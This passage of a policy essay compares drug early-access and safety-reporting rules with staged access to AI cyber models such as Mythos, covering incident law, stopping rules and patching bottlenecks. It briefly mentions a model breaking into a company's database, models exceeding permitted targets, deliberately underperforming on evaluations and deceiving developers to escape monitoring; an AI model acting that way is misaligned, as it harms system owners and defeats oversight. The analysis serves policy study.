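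If all three conditions hold, the company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA and every investigator using the drug. If the reaction killed the patient or put them in immediate danger of dying, the company must also tell the FDA within seven days.

The 15-day period starts only when the company decides that the event qualifies, so a company can gain time by investigating slowly, whereas the seven-day period starts when the company first learns of the event. An AI rule should use the seven-day period's starting point, because a developer may need months to work out why a model misbehaved.

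Deciding what caused an event can be difficult. A single case of liver injury may be enough to report, because such injuries are uncommon and drugs are a well-known cause. A single heart attack in an elderly patient is usually not enough, so the company has to compare how often heart attacks happen with and without the drug. Similarly, if a log shows an AI model deleting a hospital's files, one case is enough. If a server crashes during a scan, the hospital needs to know how often its servers crash when no scan is running.

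The rules also require companies to review safety information from any source, including animal studies and unpublished papers. A company can file a report without admitting that its drug caused the harm. AI developers and their customers would benefit from the same protection, since fear of a lawsuit is a strong reason not to report harm.

### What expanded access adds and Right to Try leaves out

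Expanded access takes place outside trials, but serious reactions must still be reported. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Reporting Requirements for Single-Patient EA*, a doctor treating one patient must report serious and unexpected events to the company and the FDA within 7 or 15 days. After treatment, the FDA receives a written summary of the results, good or bad. Programmes that last a year or longer need annual reports.

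FDA's *Expanded Access* suggests that a bad reaction in a very sick patient seldom damages a drug's prospects, though companies worry that it will. A review of more than 10,000 expanded access applications, involving over 1,000 company drug programmes, found only two cases in which the FDA had put a programme on hold. The agency knows of no drug that it refused to approve because of such data.

Right to Try requires much less. The company sends the FDA one summary a year, giving the number of doses and patients, the uses of the drug and any "known" serious adverse events. *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (FDA, 2022) defines a known event as one the company is aware of. One commenter wanted companies to be required to ask about serious events, but the FDA declined, saying this might not produce relevant information. It estimated that the summaries would cost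 the whole industry about $5,300 a year.

In its defence, the FDA says companies must still send ordinary safety reports about suspected reactions, but a company can report only the reactions it hears about. The U.S. Code's *Investigational drugs for use by eligible patients* exempts Right to Try treatment from the federal trial regulations, which include the investigator's duty to report to the sponsor. A doctor could therefore see a serious reaction and have no duty under those regulations to tell the company.

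The law limits only the FDA's use of bad outcomes against a drug, so the agency is free to use good ones. It can override the limit on safety grounds only if a senior official justifies this in writing, though a company can also ask the agency to use the outcomes. The FDA's annual figures show that it used no outcomes, good or bad, in its review of any drug supplied under the law from 2018 to 2024.

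### Can early access data support approval?

Regulators disagree about how much weight to give results from patients who received a drug as treatment. In its 2007 guideline, the European Medicines Agency calls clinical trials "practically the only means" of getting reliable data on whether a drug works and is safe. Polak, Cucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines*, reply that regulators already use data from patients treated under expanded access. By 2018, the European agency or the FDA had approved 49 uses of drugs based partly or wholly on such data. For cholic acid, which treats rare disorders of bile production, all the evidence came from two expanded access programmes, with 63 and 22 patients.

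Polak and colleagues also give an example of how expanded-access data can mislead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 105,000 Americans received convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood, through expanded access. An early analysis suggested that it helped, but later randomised trials did not confirm that it improved outcomes for hospital patients. Despite its size, the programme had no comparison group, and it enrolled its patients before the trials had finished.

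Countries have very different rules on collecting data from early access patients. Austria does not allow doctors to collect safety and effectiveness data systematically when they treat a named patient with an unapproved drug. *OP36 Real-World Data From Early Access Programs In France* (Thomassin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that France has required data on every early access patient since a 2021 reform. Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access Data Can Support Approval Decisions, US FDA Says* reported that FDA officials said the data can support approval but opposed new regulation because they feared it would discourage early access.

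France has the better policy, because patients who take an unproven drug bear its risks whether or not anyone learns from their treatment. But the plasma case shows that more data does not make up for the lack of a comparison. Quartz reported that Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla credited Mythos with finding more flaws than their usual methods could have. They may well be right, but a fair test would apply the usual methods to the same software, with the same time and money.

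### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

In many trials neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, so doctors cannot see whether patients on it are doing worse. A small group of experts, called a data monitoring committee or board, can see this. It reviews the results while the trial is running and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop it.

The FDA's 2006 guidance says a data monitoring committee can have as few as three members, and most include doctors and at least one statistician. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA's draft replacement, recommends that members have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from payment for committee work. It also recommends a written charter, ideally before the first patient joins, that states which data the committee will see and what it may recommend.

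Committees need stopping rules because a result can look convincing by chance. If researchers check a useless drug five times and accept a 5% risk of a false positive each time, their overall risk is about 14%. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial plans, gives an example that uses the O'Brien-Fleming method, which requires very strong evidence early and less later. With one check halfway and one at the end, the thresholds are roughly 0.5% and 4.8%, which keeps the overall risk at 5%.

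Under the FDA's draft, a trial can be stopped for harm on weaker evidence than for benefit. This is sensible because stopping a trial of a good drug too early loses time, while continuing to test a harmful one injures more participants.

An AI developer could write a simple rule of this kind. If it estimates from tests that a model goes outside its permitted targets in 1 of every 1,000 jobs, it would expect two such events in the first 2,000 jobs and might promise to pause at six. If the estimate was right, the developer would have about a 1.7% chance of pausing unnecessarily. If the true rate was five times higher, it would have about a 93% chance of pausing. For an event as grave as an attack on a hospital, the developer should pause after the first one.

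FDA regulations require a monitoring committee only for emergency research that enrols some patients without their consent. An unconscious patient cannot look after their own interests, so someone independent has to do it for them. The owner of a system that an early user's model might attack is in a similar position. Protecting such owners is a better reason for an independent AI committee than protecting the early users.

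### What Glasswing's members could disclose

Anthropic published a first update on Project Glasswing on 22 May 2026, halfway through the 90 days it had given itself for a public report. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of disclosures and found only about a tenth of the claimed findings there.

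Anthropic has good reason to withhold some details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. For many flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the description was written before the hash was published. But a hash does not show whether the flaw is serious. Letting an independent reviewer read the descriptions in confidence would address more of Schneier's complaint.

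At first, project members could not share their findings outside the project. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that, according to Anthropic, the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers knew they were involved.

In May, Anthropic began telling members that they could share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Members still had to follow responsible disclosure, which means giving a software owner time to fix a flaw before publishing it. That month Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. He was right, because a confidentiality clause that protects a member can leave other users of the same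 software exposed.

The new terms let members decide what to share. A bank could tell its regulator that Mythos had found a flaw in its payment software, but if Mythos crashed the software during the scan, the terms didn't require the bank to report it. Doctors in expanded access are allowed to share what they find and are also required to report problems.

*Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a forum post, suggests that every organisation with early access should regularly publish its opinion on whether a model is safe to release. The opinions would be advisory, and over time people could see whose judgement had been reliable. A commenter objected that Glasswing's members were there to use the model, not to evaluate it. But doctors in expanded access are also there to treat a patient, and they still have to report. A short account of what went wrong would be a reasonable condition of early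 access, and more useful than a general verdict on safety.

### AI incident-reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

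The definition is narrow. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

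Most of the known incidents of 2026 would probably not have to be reported under SB 53. The strangers who used Mythos Preview did not take its weights, and nobody was hurt when Claude Mythos 5 entered a security company's database. A drug company must report a single unexpected hospital stay if evidence suggests its drug caused it, but SB 53 mostly requires reports only after a disaster or an injury.

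European Union rules cover more. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
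|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Mythos 5's break-in could plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether a laboratory test that reached the real internet by mistake falls under that exception.

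Both sets of rules apply to the developer. The European code asks developers to tell users how to report an incident, but does not require users to report one. As with Right to Try, the person most likely to see the harm first may have no duty to report it.

### Who has to tell the victim?

Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a developer to notify an outsider whose system its model has damaged. The reports go to officials, and California exempts them from its public records law. Officials could warn the victim, but the warning might take weeks to arrive.

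Medicine's reporting rules also leave bystanders without a warning. Reports of a reaction go to the company, the FDA and the investigators, and a monitoring committee may recommend telling participants about a new risk and asking for their consent again.

Data-breach laws help somewhat, but they usually require the organisation that lost the data to tell its customers. It cannot do so if it has not noticed the intrusion, and neither of the companies that Anthropic reached about its models' break-ins had noticed anything.

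Whoever discovers the harm first should have to warn those affected. If a bank sees that its AI agent has entered a supplier's network, the bank should warn the supplier directly and tell the developer. If the developer finds the intrusion in its own records, it should warn the supplier without waiting for the bank. A deadline of a few days would be realistic, because the first warning needs to include only what happened and which system to check, and a full explanation can follow.

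### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose 200 organisations use a new model and none reports a serious event. The true rate could still be about 1.5%, so the record doesn't show that the model is safe.

To see why, suppose each organisation has the same chance *p* of a serious event, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 200 has one is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* = 1.49%. If the true rate were higher, a record of no events would be less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 1.49% the upper limit at 95% confidence.

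A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. If nothing has happened in *n* cases, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The rule also explains why the 18 infections in the UK's COVID-19 study could not exclude a fairly common harm.

| Organisations with no serious event | Upper limit on the true rate | Events at that rate among 100,000 organisations |
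|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than the upper limit. But even if a trial with 200 organisations recorded no serious events, a developer that wants to offer the model to 100,000 could not rule out 1,500 such events. A single event among the 200 would raise the limit to about 2.4%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every event and reports it. If organisations detect only half of the events, the limit doubles to 3%. The rate applies only to the length of the trial. If the 200 organisations used the model for three months, a rate of 1.5% would be nearly 6% over a year.

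Repeated scans at one organisation are not independent tests. A bank's scans, for example, all run on the same network under the same staff, and would never reveal a fault that appears only on old hospital equipment. A developer might prefer to count scans instead of organisations. If each of the 200 organisations ran 1,000 scans without trouble, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 67,000 per scan. But the rule assumes independent tests, so that limit would not be reliable.

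### Why vetted users say little about malicious ones

Early users can report which flaws the model finds, how often it damages a system, how many of its warnings are false alarms and how often its filters block legitimate work. A developer may learn more about the model's faults from a month of such use than from a year of laboratory testing.

Vetted early users reveal almost nothing about how criminals would use the model after general release, because the developer chose them for not being criminals. Even a random group of 200 would be too small. If 1 in 10,000 members of the public would use the model to attack someone, such a group would have a 98% chance of including no attackers, yet a release to a million people would reach about 100. Vetting makes an attacker even less likely to appear in the trial, so the trial's record would look equally clean whether the public contained 100 attackers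 or none.

Medicine has a selection problem too, but it usually makes a drug look worse than it is. The FDA notes that expanded access patients may be sicker than trial patients and may be taking other treatments, so it is hard to tell whether the drug caused what happens to them. Early AI users differ from the public because many have good security teams and reasons to behave well, so their experience will instead tend to make a general release look safer than it would be.

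This is a problem for the part of the Glasswing Standard proposal that predicts bug reports will dwindle as a model becomes ready for release. Fewer reports would suggest that defenders had fixed most of what they could find with the model, but would not show whether a thief could get past the model's filters or use it against the many organisations that had not installed the fixes.

### Evidence that could fill the gap

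Developers can hire people to act like attackers, and red teams already try to make models produce dangerous material. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises usually end when the material appears, before anyone checks whether the attacker could have used it or found the same thing with a search engine. Ordinary benchmarks can also be unreliable because a model may deliberately underperform during evaluation.

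Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift with a three-way comparison. This would help here because the results for the AI alone show whether people add anything to the model's answer or merely pass it on. To test whether a model helps beginners, researchers would recruit beginners and give them a safe substitute for the dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice network.

Studies need enough participants to detect a real danger, because missing one is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase in success that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold increase. If 10% of beginners succeed without the AI and 50% with it, about 30 people per group would be enough. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 325 per group. A small study could therefore easily find "no significant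 difference" even if a model doubles the number of successful attackers.

Studies with people take months, and a newer model may be out before they finish. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using older studies to predict a new model's effect from its benchmark scores, then running new experiments when the prediction looks worrying. That would save time, but the prediction could fail when a model gains an ability that its predecessors lacked.

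A developer can also test its safeguards on unvetted users by releasing a weaker model first. In April, Anthropic planned to launch new cyber filters with a Claude Opus model that was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, so it could improve them at lower risk. Attackers who try to get past such filters give the developer evidence it cannot get from a vetted bank. But they may try much harder to reach a stronger model, so it is easier to learn from this test that a filter is bad than that it is good enough.

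### Monitoring and users' privacy

Developers need records of use to catch misuse and count harmful events, but early users have good reasons to object. A bank's requests to a security model show where the bank is vulnerable, and a hospital's may contain patients' details. If a developer kept the records of hundreds of such customers, one break-in could expose them all, along with other people who never agreed to share their information.

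When a customer's contract prevents OpenAI from keeping its data, automated monitors can still check each request as it arrives, but staff cannot later search past requests for a pattern they did not know about at the time. Anthropic has the same problem with its exempt customers. These gaps also weaken the statistics. If 50 of 200 organisations kept no records and reported nothing, a clean record would cover only 150, and the upper limit would rise from 1.5% to 2%.

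Some medical practices would reduce the conflict. In its Right to Try rule, the FDA recommends that companies use numbers to identify patients who had a serious event, and does not ask for their doctors' names. An AI incident report could likewise describe the model's actions and the damage without naming the bank or including its code. The developer would need the name only to stop the harm or warn a victim.

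In clinical trials, monitoring committees see confidential results but give the sponsor only their recommendations. An AI programme could handle full records in a similar way. An independent reviewer would examine a hospital's flagged requests and tell the developer only whether to investigate, restrict the account or do nothing. The hospital would have to trust one more organisation, but that organisation would not be trying to sell it software or improve its own models.

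Customers could also store the records themselves and hand them over after an incident. This protects their privacy, but a dishonest customer could delete the evidence, so the storage would have to prevent changes and someone else would need the power to open it. If a model can write working attacks, its developer should refuse access to any organisation that will accept neither arrangement nor ordinary data retention. That organisation could still use a public model, whose filters do not depend on anyone reading the organisation's records afterwards.

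## When does early access for some protect everyone else?

Early access to a dangerous AI model puts outsiders at risk, but it can also leave them safer overall. If a software company uses the model to find a flaw and then fixes it, no attacker can use that flaw against anyone who installs the fix, even if the attacker later gets an equally good model.

Medicine has no close equivalent to giving defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws. Vaccinating nurses before an epidemic also protects their patients, but a virus can't use the vaccine. The model can help attackers as well as defenders, so it matters who gets it first.

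### The head-start argument

A head start is the period in which defenders hold a capability that attackers do not yet have. The case for giving defenders one has four premises:

1. Other developers will soon build models with the same skills, so withholding one model only delays the danger.
2. Many of the flaws that attackers would exploit with those models already exist, and defenders can look for them now.
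3. A fairly small number of organisations maintain the software that most people depend on, so even a restricted programme can fix a lot of it.
4. A repaired flaw stays repaired, so everyone is safer when attackers catch up.

Anthropic was thinking similarly before it launched Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that a leaked draft of a company post warned of coming models that could "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

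If the first premise is right, withholding a model from everyone also harms the people whom defenders could have protected in time. The fourth premise is the weakest, because programmers keep writing code with new flaws, a better model may find old flaws that its predecessor missed, and some repairs fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI systems on both attack and repair, partly with flaws that were not yet public. A repair that stopped the original attack could still fail against a later one, and which task the AI did better varied with the system and the type of flaw.

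### Three ways to favour defenders

Policy researchers call this strategy differential access and describe three approaches to it. A developer chooses among them based mainly on how dangerous the capability is.

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk ones, such as those that open models already have | Anyone, with subsidies or practical help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
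| Manage access | Medium- and higher-risk ones | Vetted defenders, in tiers with different safeguards | Complex to run, and can leave out small organisations |
| Deny by default | Those that could give a criminal group the skills of a hostile state | A few highly trusted defenders | Everyone else lacks a tool that hostile states may already have |

The developer rates a model by its most dangerous skill. A model that writes malware as well as a beginner but finds flaws as well as a government agency is rated at the agency's level. The developer then considers how well each defender could use and protect the model, and how many other people depend on that defender.

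Those two tests often conflict. Schools and water utilities are frequent targets, but they are among the least able to keep a dangerous model secure. The usual answer is to give the model to the companies that supply their software. This works if the supplier's patch reaches the utility, but it doesn't fix a weak password or a machine that nobody updates. A developer or government could run the model and carry out authorised test attacks to show these organisations where they are vulnerable, which would help them even if access is denied by default.

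Anthropic now uses all three approaches for different strengths of the same capability. Glasswing began close to deny by default, the Cyber Verification Program manages access in tiers, and anyone may ask the public models to review code. The tiers greatly change what users can do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. For users without special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34. The test shows that the safeguards stop direct requests, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who spends weeks trying to get round them.

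### How long should defenders go first?

Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies the question with an economic model of a bank and an attacker. Both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. Policy sets how long the bank has the AI model before the attacker gets it, and how much liability there is for harm from a breach. This head start gives the bank time to remove flaws, and liability determines how hard it works during that time.

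Partial repair is less useful than it sounds because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a bank has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. A breach is almost certain. If the bank repairs 80 flaws, the chance of a breach is still 88%. Repairing 95 lowers it to 41%, and repairing 99 lowers it to 10%.

Gans finds that partial liability can be better than making the bank pay for all the harm, even when the bank has some time to prepare. Full liability would lead the bank to repair more, but an attacker who expects those repairs has a reason to search faster, before the flaws are fixed. Suppose stronger liability makes the bank spend another $3 million on defence. Expected losses might fall by $5 million if the attacker's behaviour stayed the same, but by only $2 million, less than the extra spending, if the attacker hurries.

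A longer window weakens this effect, because an attacker who doesn't have the model cannot use it to speed up an attack. So the best level of liability stays the same or rises as the window gets longer, and with a long enough window, full liability is best. However, everyone else who could benefit from the model also has to wait. When they lose a lot by waiting, a shorter window with partial liability can be better.

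Depending on these costs and benefits, the best policy in Gans's model may be to withhold the AI model, stage access to it or release it immediately. The reasoning behind the choice is fairly intuitive:

- **Withholding** makes sense if wider access would do more harm than good even after the bank had prepared.
- **Staged access** makes sense if the window would prevent enough harm to justify making other users wait.
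- **Immediate release** makes sense if other users would gain a great deal and a window would prevent few breaches.

When AI progress makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access is best in a wider range of cases. The window does not necessarily need to be longer, and one plausible reason is that the bank also finds its flaws sooner.

The model is useful because it shows that a longer head start is not always better. But its policy results apply when the bank starts with little exposure, so they may not hold for a hospital that runs a lot of old software. Because it includes only one bank, the model also leaves out the main benefit claimed for Glasswing, that one organisation's repair can protect millions of others.

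### What Glasswing has found and fixed

By 22 May 2026, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

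Firefox is close to the ideal case for the head-start argument. Mozilla has paid staff who control the code, and most copies of the browser update automatically, so people who have never heard of Glasswing received the fixes.

Anthropic also used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The scan flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and agreed that 1,094 were serious.

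Maintainers had repaired far fewer of the flaws. Anthropic estimated that it had told them about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. It said the number was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Later figures show whether the first reason alone explains the gap. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for flaws of all severities, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

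| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. Some of the unpatched reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check. Even so, the gap five months later is too large to be explained only by how recent some reports were.

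The newest figures from partners are much larger. The Hacker News reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning had added 5,500 verified flaws by October. Reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as serious. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That extrapolation could be too high, since partners who had found many flaws may have been more willing to answer.

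These totals measure how many flaws were found, not how many were fixed. Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix flaws in their own products without saying so (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). Glasswing's greatest benefit could therefore be in work that outsiders can't check.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

VulnCheck doubts that Glasswing has found much that matters. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 on the same date. VulnCheck took its count from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which the company updates in occasional batches.

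The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence that the danger is exaggerated, because the number would also be low if defenders repaired flaws before attackers found them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that nobody has repaired.

VulnCheck's evidence about quality is more troubling. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. The 94.2% accuracy rate on Anthropic's dashboard covers findings that security firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that others had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers can therefore waste a lot of work on reports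 even when the accuracy rate is high.

### Why repair sets the value of a head start

A defender who knows about a flaw is no safer until someone writes and installs a patch. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, since nobody could know how long the others would take.

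The speed of repair limits the benefit of a head start. Let *H* be the length of the head start and *T* the average time to find a flaw, write the patch and install it. If each flaw has the same chance of repair every day, the share repaired before attackers catch up is 1 − e^(−*H*/*T*), where e is about 2.718.

| Head start | Average repair time of 1 month | 6 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
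| 3 months | 95% | 39% | 12% |
| 6 months | 99.8% | 63% | 22% |
| 12 months | More than 99.9% | 86% | 39% |

In this calculation, halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the head start. A developer has little control over when its rivals catch up, but it can pay for people to check reports and write patches. On the earlier assumptions, even a bank that repaired 86 of its 100 flaws would still have a 77% chance of a breach.

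*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling flaws as a queue of repair jobs. Attackers gather around each flaw until someone patches it. In this model, finding and patching flaws are separate bottlenecks, and if attackers' activity outgrows either one, the expected number of attacks grows without limit. A programme that speeds up finding flaws but not patching them may therefore do little good.

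Human checking is already a bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. OSS Scanner partly avoids this by sending reports to projects that choose to receive them, but volunteers then have to check those reports.

Companies that own the affected code can often fix it faster than open-source maintainers can. In three weeks, businesses using Claude Security, a product for scanning code, patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The two groups may have faced different kinds of flaws, but the contrast suggests that a weaker model can do more good than a stronger one if its users have the staff and authority to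 fix the flaws.

AI can also write the patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. But The Hacker News warns that AI-written patches can create new security problems, so people still have to review them. Developers should therefore fund fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them, and avoid sending volunteers more reports than they can handle.

### Who is worse off in the meantime?

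Organisations outside a programme can become less safe before they become safer. When a patch is released, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. After joining Glasswing, the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual in one release. A company with a large security team can test and install these quickly, but a small hospital may take months.

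Publishing a flaw can create a similar problem. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before revealing it, with extra time for users to install a patch if one appears sooner. Google's flaw-finding team will cut its limit to 30 days in 2028, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). A firm deadline pressures slow companies and limits how long users remain unaware of the danger. But if maintainers can't keep up, a shorter deadline will also give attackers details of more flaws that have no patch.

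*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the effects of giving AI to both attackers and defenders or to only one side. If AI makes both attack and defence four times faster, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, although everything happens sooner. If only the attackers get AI, the number of open flaws rises sharply and successful attacks increase more than proportionally. An organisation outside an access programme could face this imbalance once attackers have capable models. Attackers may also target it because better-equipped organisations have become harder to break into.

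Whether a hospital that updates its software slowly is worse off overall depends on what would have happened without early access. It faces more known flaws this year than if nobody had scanned the software. But if attackers would soon have found the same flaws, the patches give it a chance to prepare. The hospital is more likely to benefit if the programme helps its members' customers install patches.

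### How long does a head start last?

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. At least one rival has moved quickly. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, reports that an OpenAI system produced the 948 exploits, which give an attacker full control of a machine, in a single run costing $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. The system also wrote a patch for every flaw.

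A rival's private model does not end a head start, since attackers don't have that model either. Several other events could, and the first to happen matters most:

- Someone steals the model or gets into an approved user's account.
- Attackers find a way round the filters on a public version.
- Another developer releases a similar model with weak safeguards.
- A similar model appears with open weights.

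For Mythos Preview, the first of these happened within a day, when the Discord group began using it. Defenders therefore cannot count on having the whole period to themselves. The head start still had some value, because access for a handful of curious strangers is very different from access for every criminal group. The second became possible in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

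Open-weight models limit how long early access can keep defenders ahead of attackers. The best ones are some months behind the leading private models, and progress is fast. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, the share that language models could find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. A developer planning an early-access programme should therefore assume a head start of months and prioritise flaws that defenders can repair in that time.

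VulnCheck's figures may contain another sign that other people are catching up. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Some of these may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice, so the figure doesn't show how quickly outsiders are catching up. Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who compiled the figures, says that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If defenders can rediscover a flaw within months, attackers probably can too.

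### What would a rise in attacks show?

A rise in cyberattacks would not by itself show that Glasswing had failed, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the project's repairs. The size of a rise can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published two months before Glasswing began, cautioned that a higher count of attacks could come from attackers using AI or from better detection.

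The same report found that AI had so far mainly sped up or scaled up existing attack methods rather than creating new ones. Established precautions therefore still matter. Anthropic recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication because they improve security without depending on any single patch. Early access for large software companies does not directly give smaller organisations these protections.

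Researchers could measure whether early access protects outsiders by comparing attacks on software that Glasswing's members had scanned with attacks on similar software they had not scanned. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose the most important software first, and attackers also prefer important targets.

### Why biology is different

The head-start argument is much weaker for models that could help someone make a dangerous virus. A software company can write a patch and send it to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can immunise people that quickly. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the US did not authorise a vaccine until December. That was exceptionally fast, and most people in the world waited longer for a dose. There is still no vaccine for HIV after four decades of research.

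If repairs take 24 months on average, a six-month head start would be long enough to fix only 22% of flaws. Even that figure is too optimistic for biology, because defenders would have to know which threats to prepare for. A model might generate many ways to make viruses more dangerous, and each could need its own vaccine or drug. Finding these dangers first would give defenders little protection and would create information that someone could steal.

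So early access to a biology model has to be justified instead by the research it makes possible. A laboratory might use the model to design a drug for an existing disease. The drug would be valuable whether or not anyone else got the model, so the benefit doesn't depend on staying ahead of attackers. As in a challenge trial, the laboratory should be able to say who would use its results and what they would do differently.

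A six-month delay could use up the whole head start of a company trying to secure its software, whereas a drug laboratory would usually lose six months of work. That loss can be serious for patients, but drug research still allows more time to test safeguards before anyone gets access.

Some biological defences are quick to improve. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and a model might help them find disguised sequences that their software misses. They could then update it much as Mozilla updates Firefox. Giving these companies the model first could protect everyone if most DNA suppliers installed the update and customers couldn't simply order from one that hadn't.

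## Who should decide on access, and who should pay for harm?

Somebody has to choose which software companies, laboratories or DNA suppliers get a dangerous model first. Developers made that choice alone until June 2026, when the US government began to take part. In medicine, a company and a willing volunteer cannot make such decisions on their own, and many countries have rules about who pays if the volunteer is hurt.

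### Why medicine adds other judges

A drug company profits if a trial goes ahead, and it knows more about the drug than the volunteers, who may be desperate or too trusting. Neither side represents bystanders or future patients. US rules therefore require review by an ethics board and, for new drugs, by the FDA. Either can stop a study that the company and the volunteers both want.

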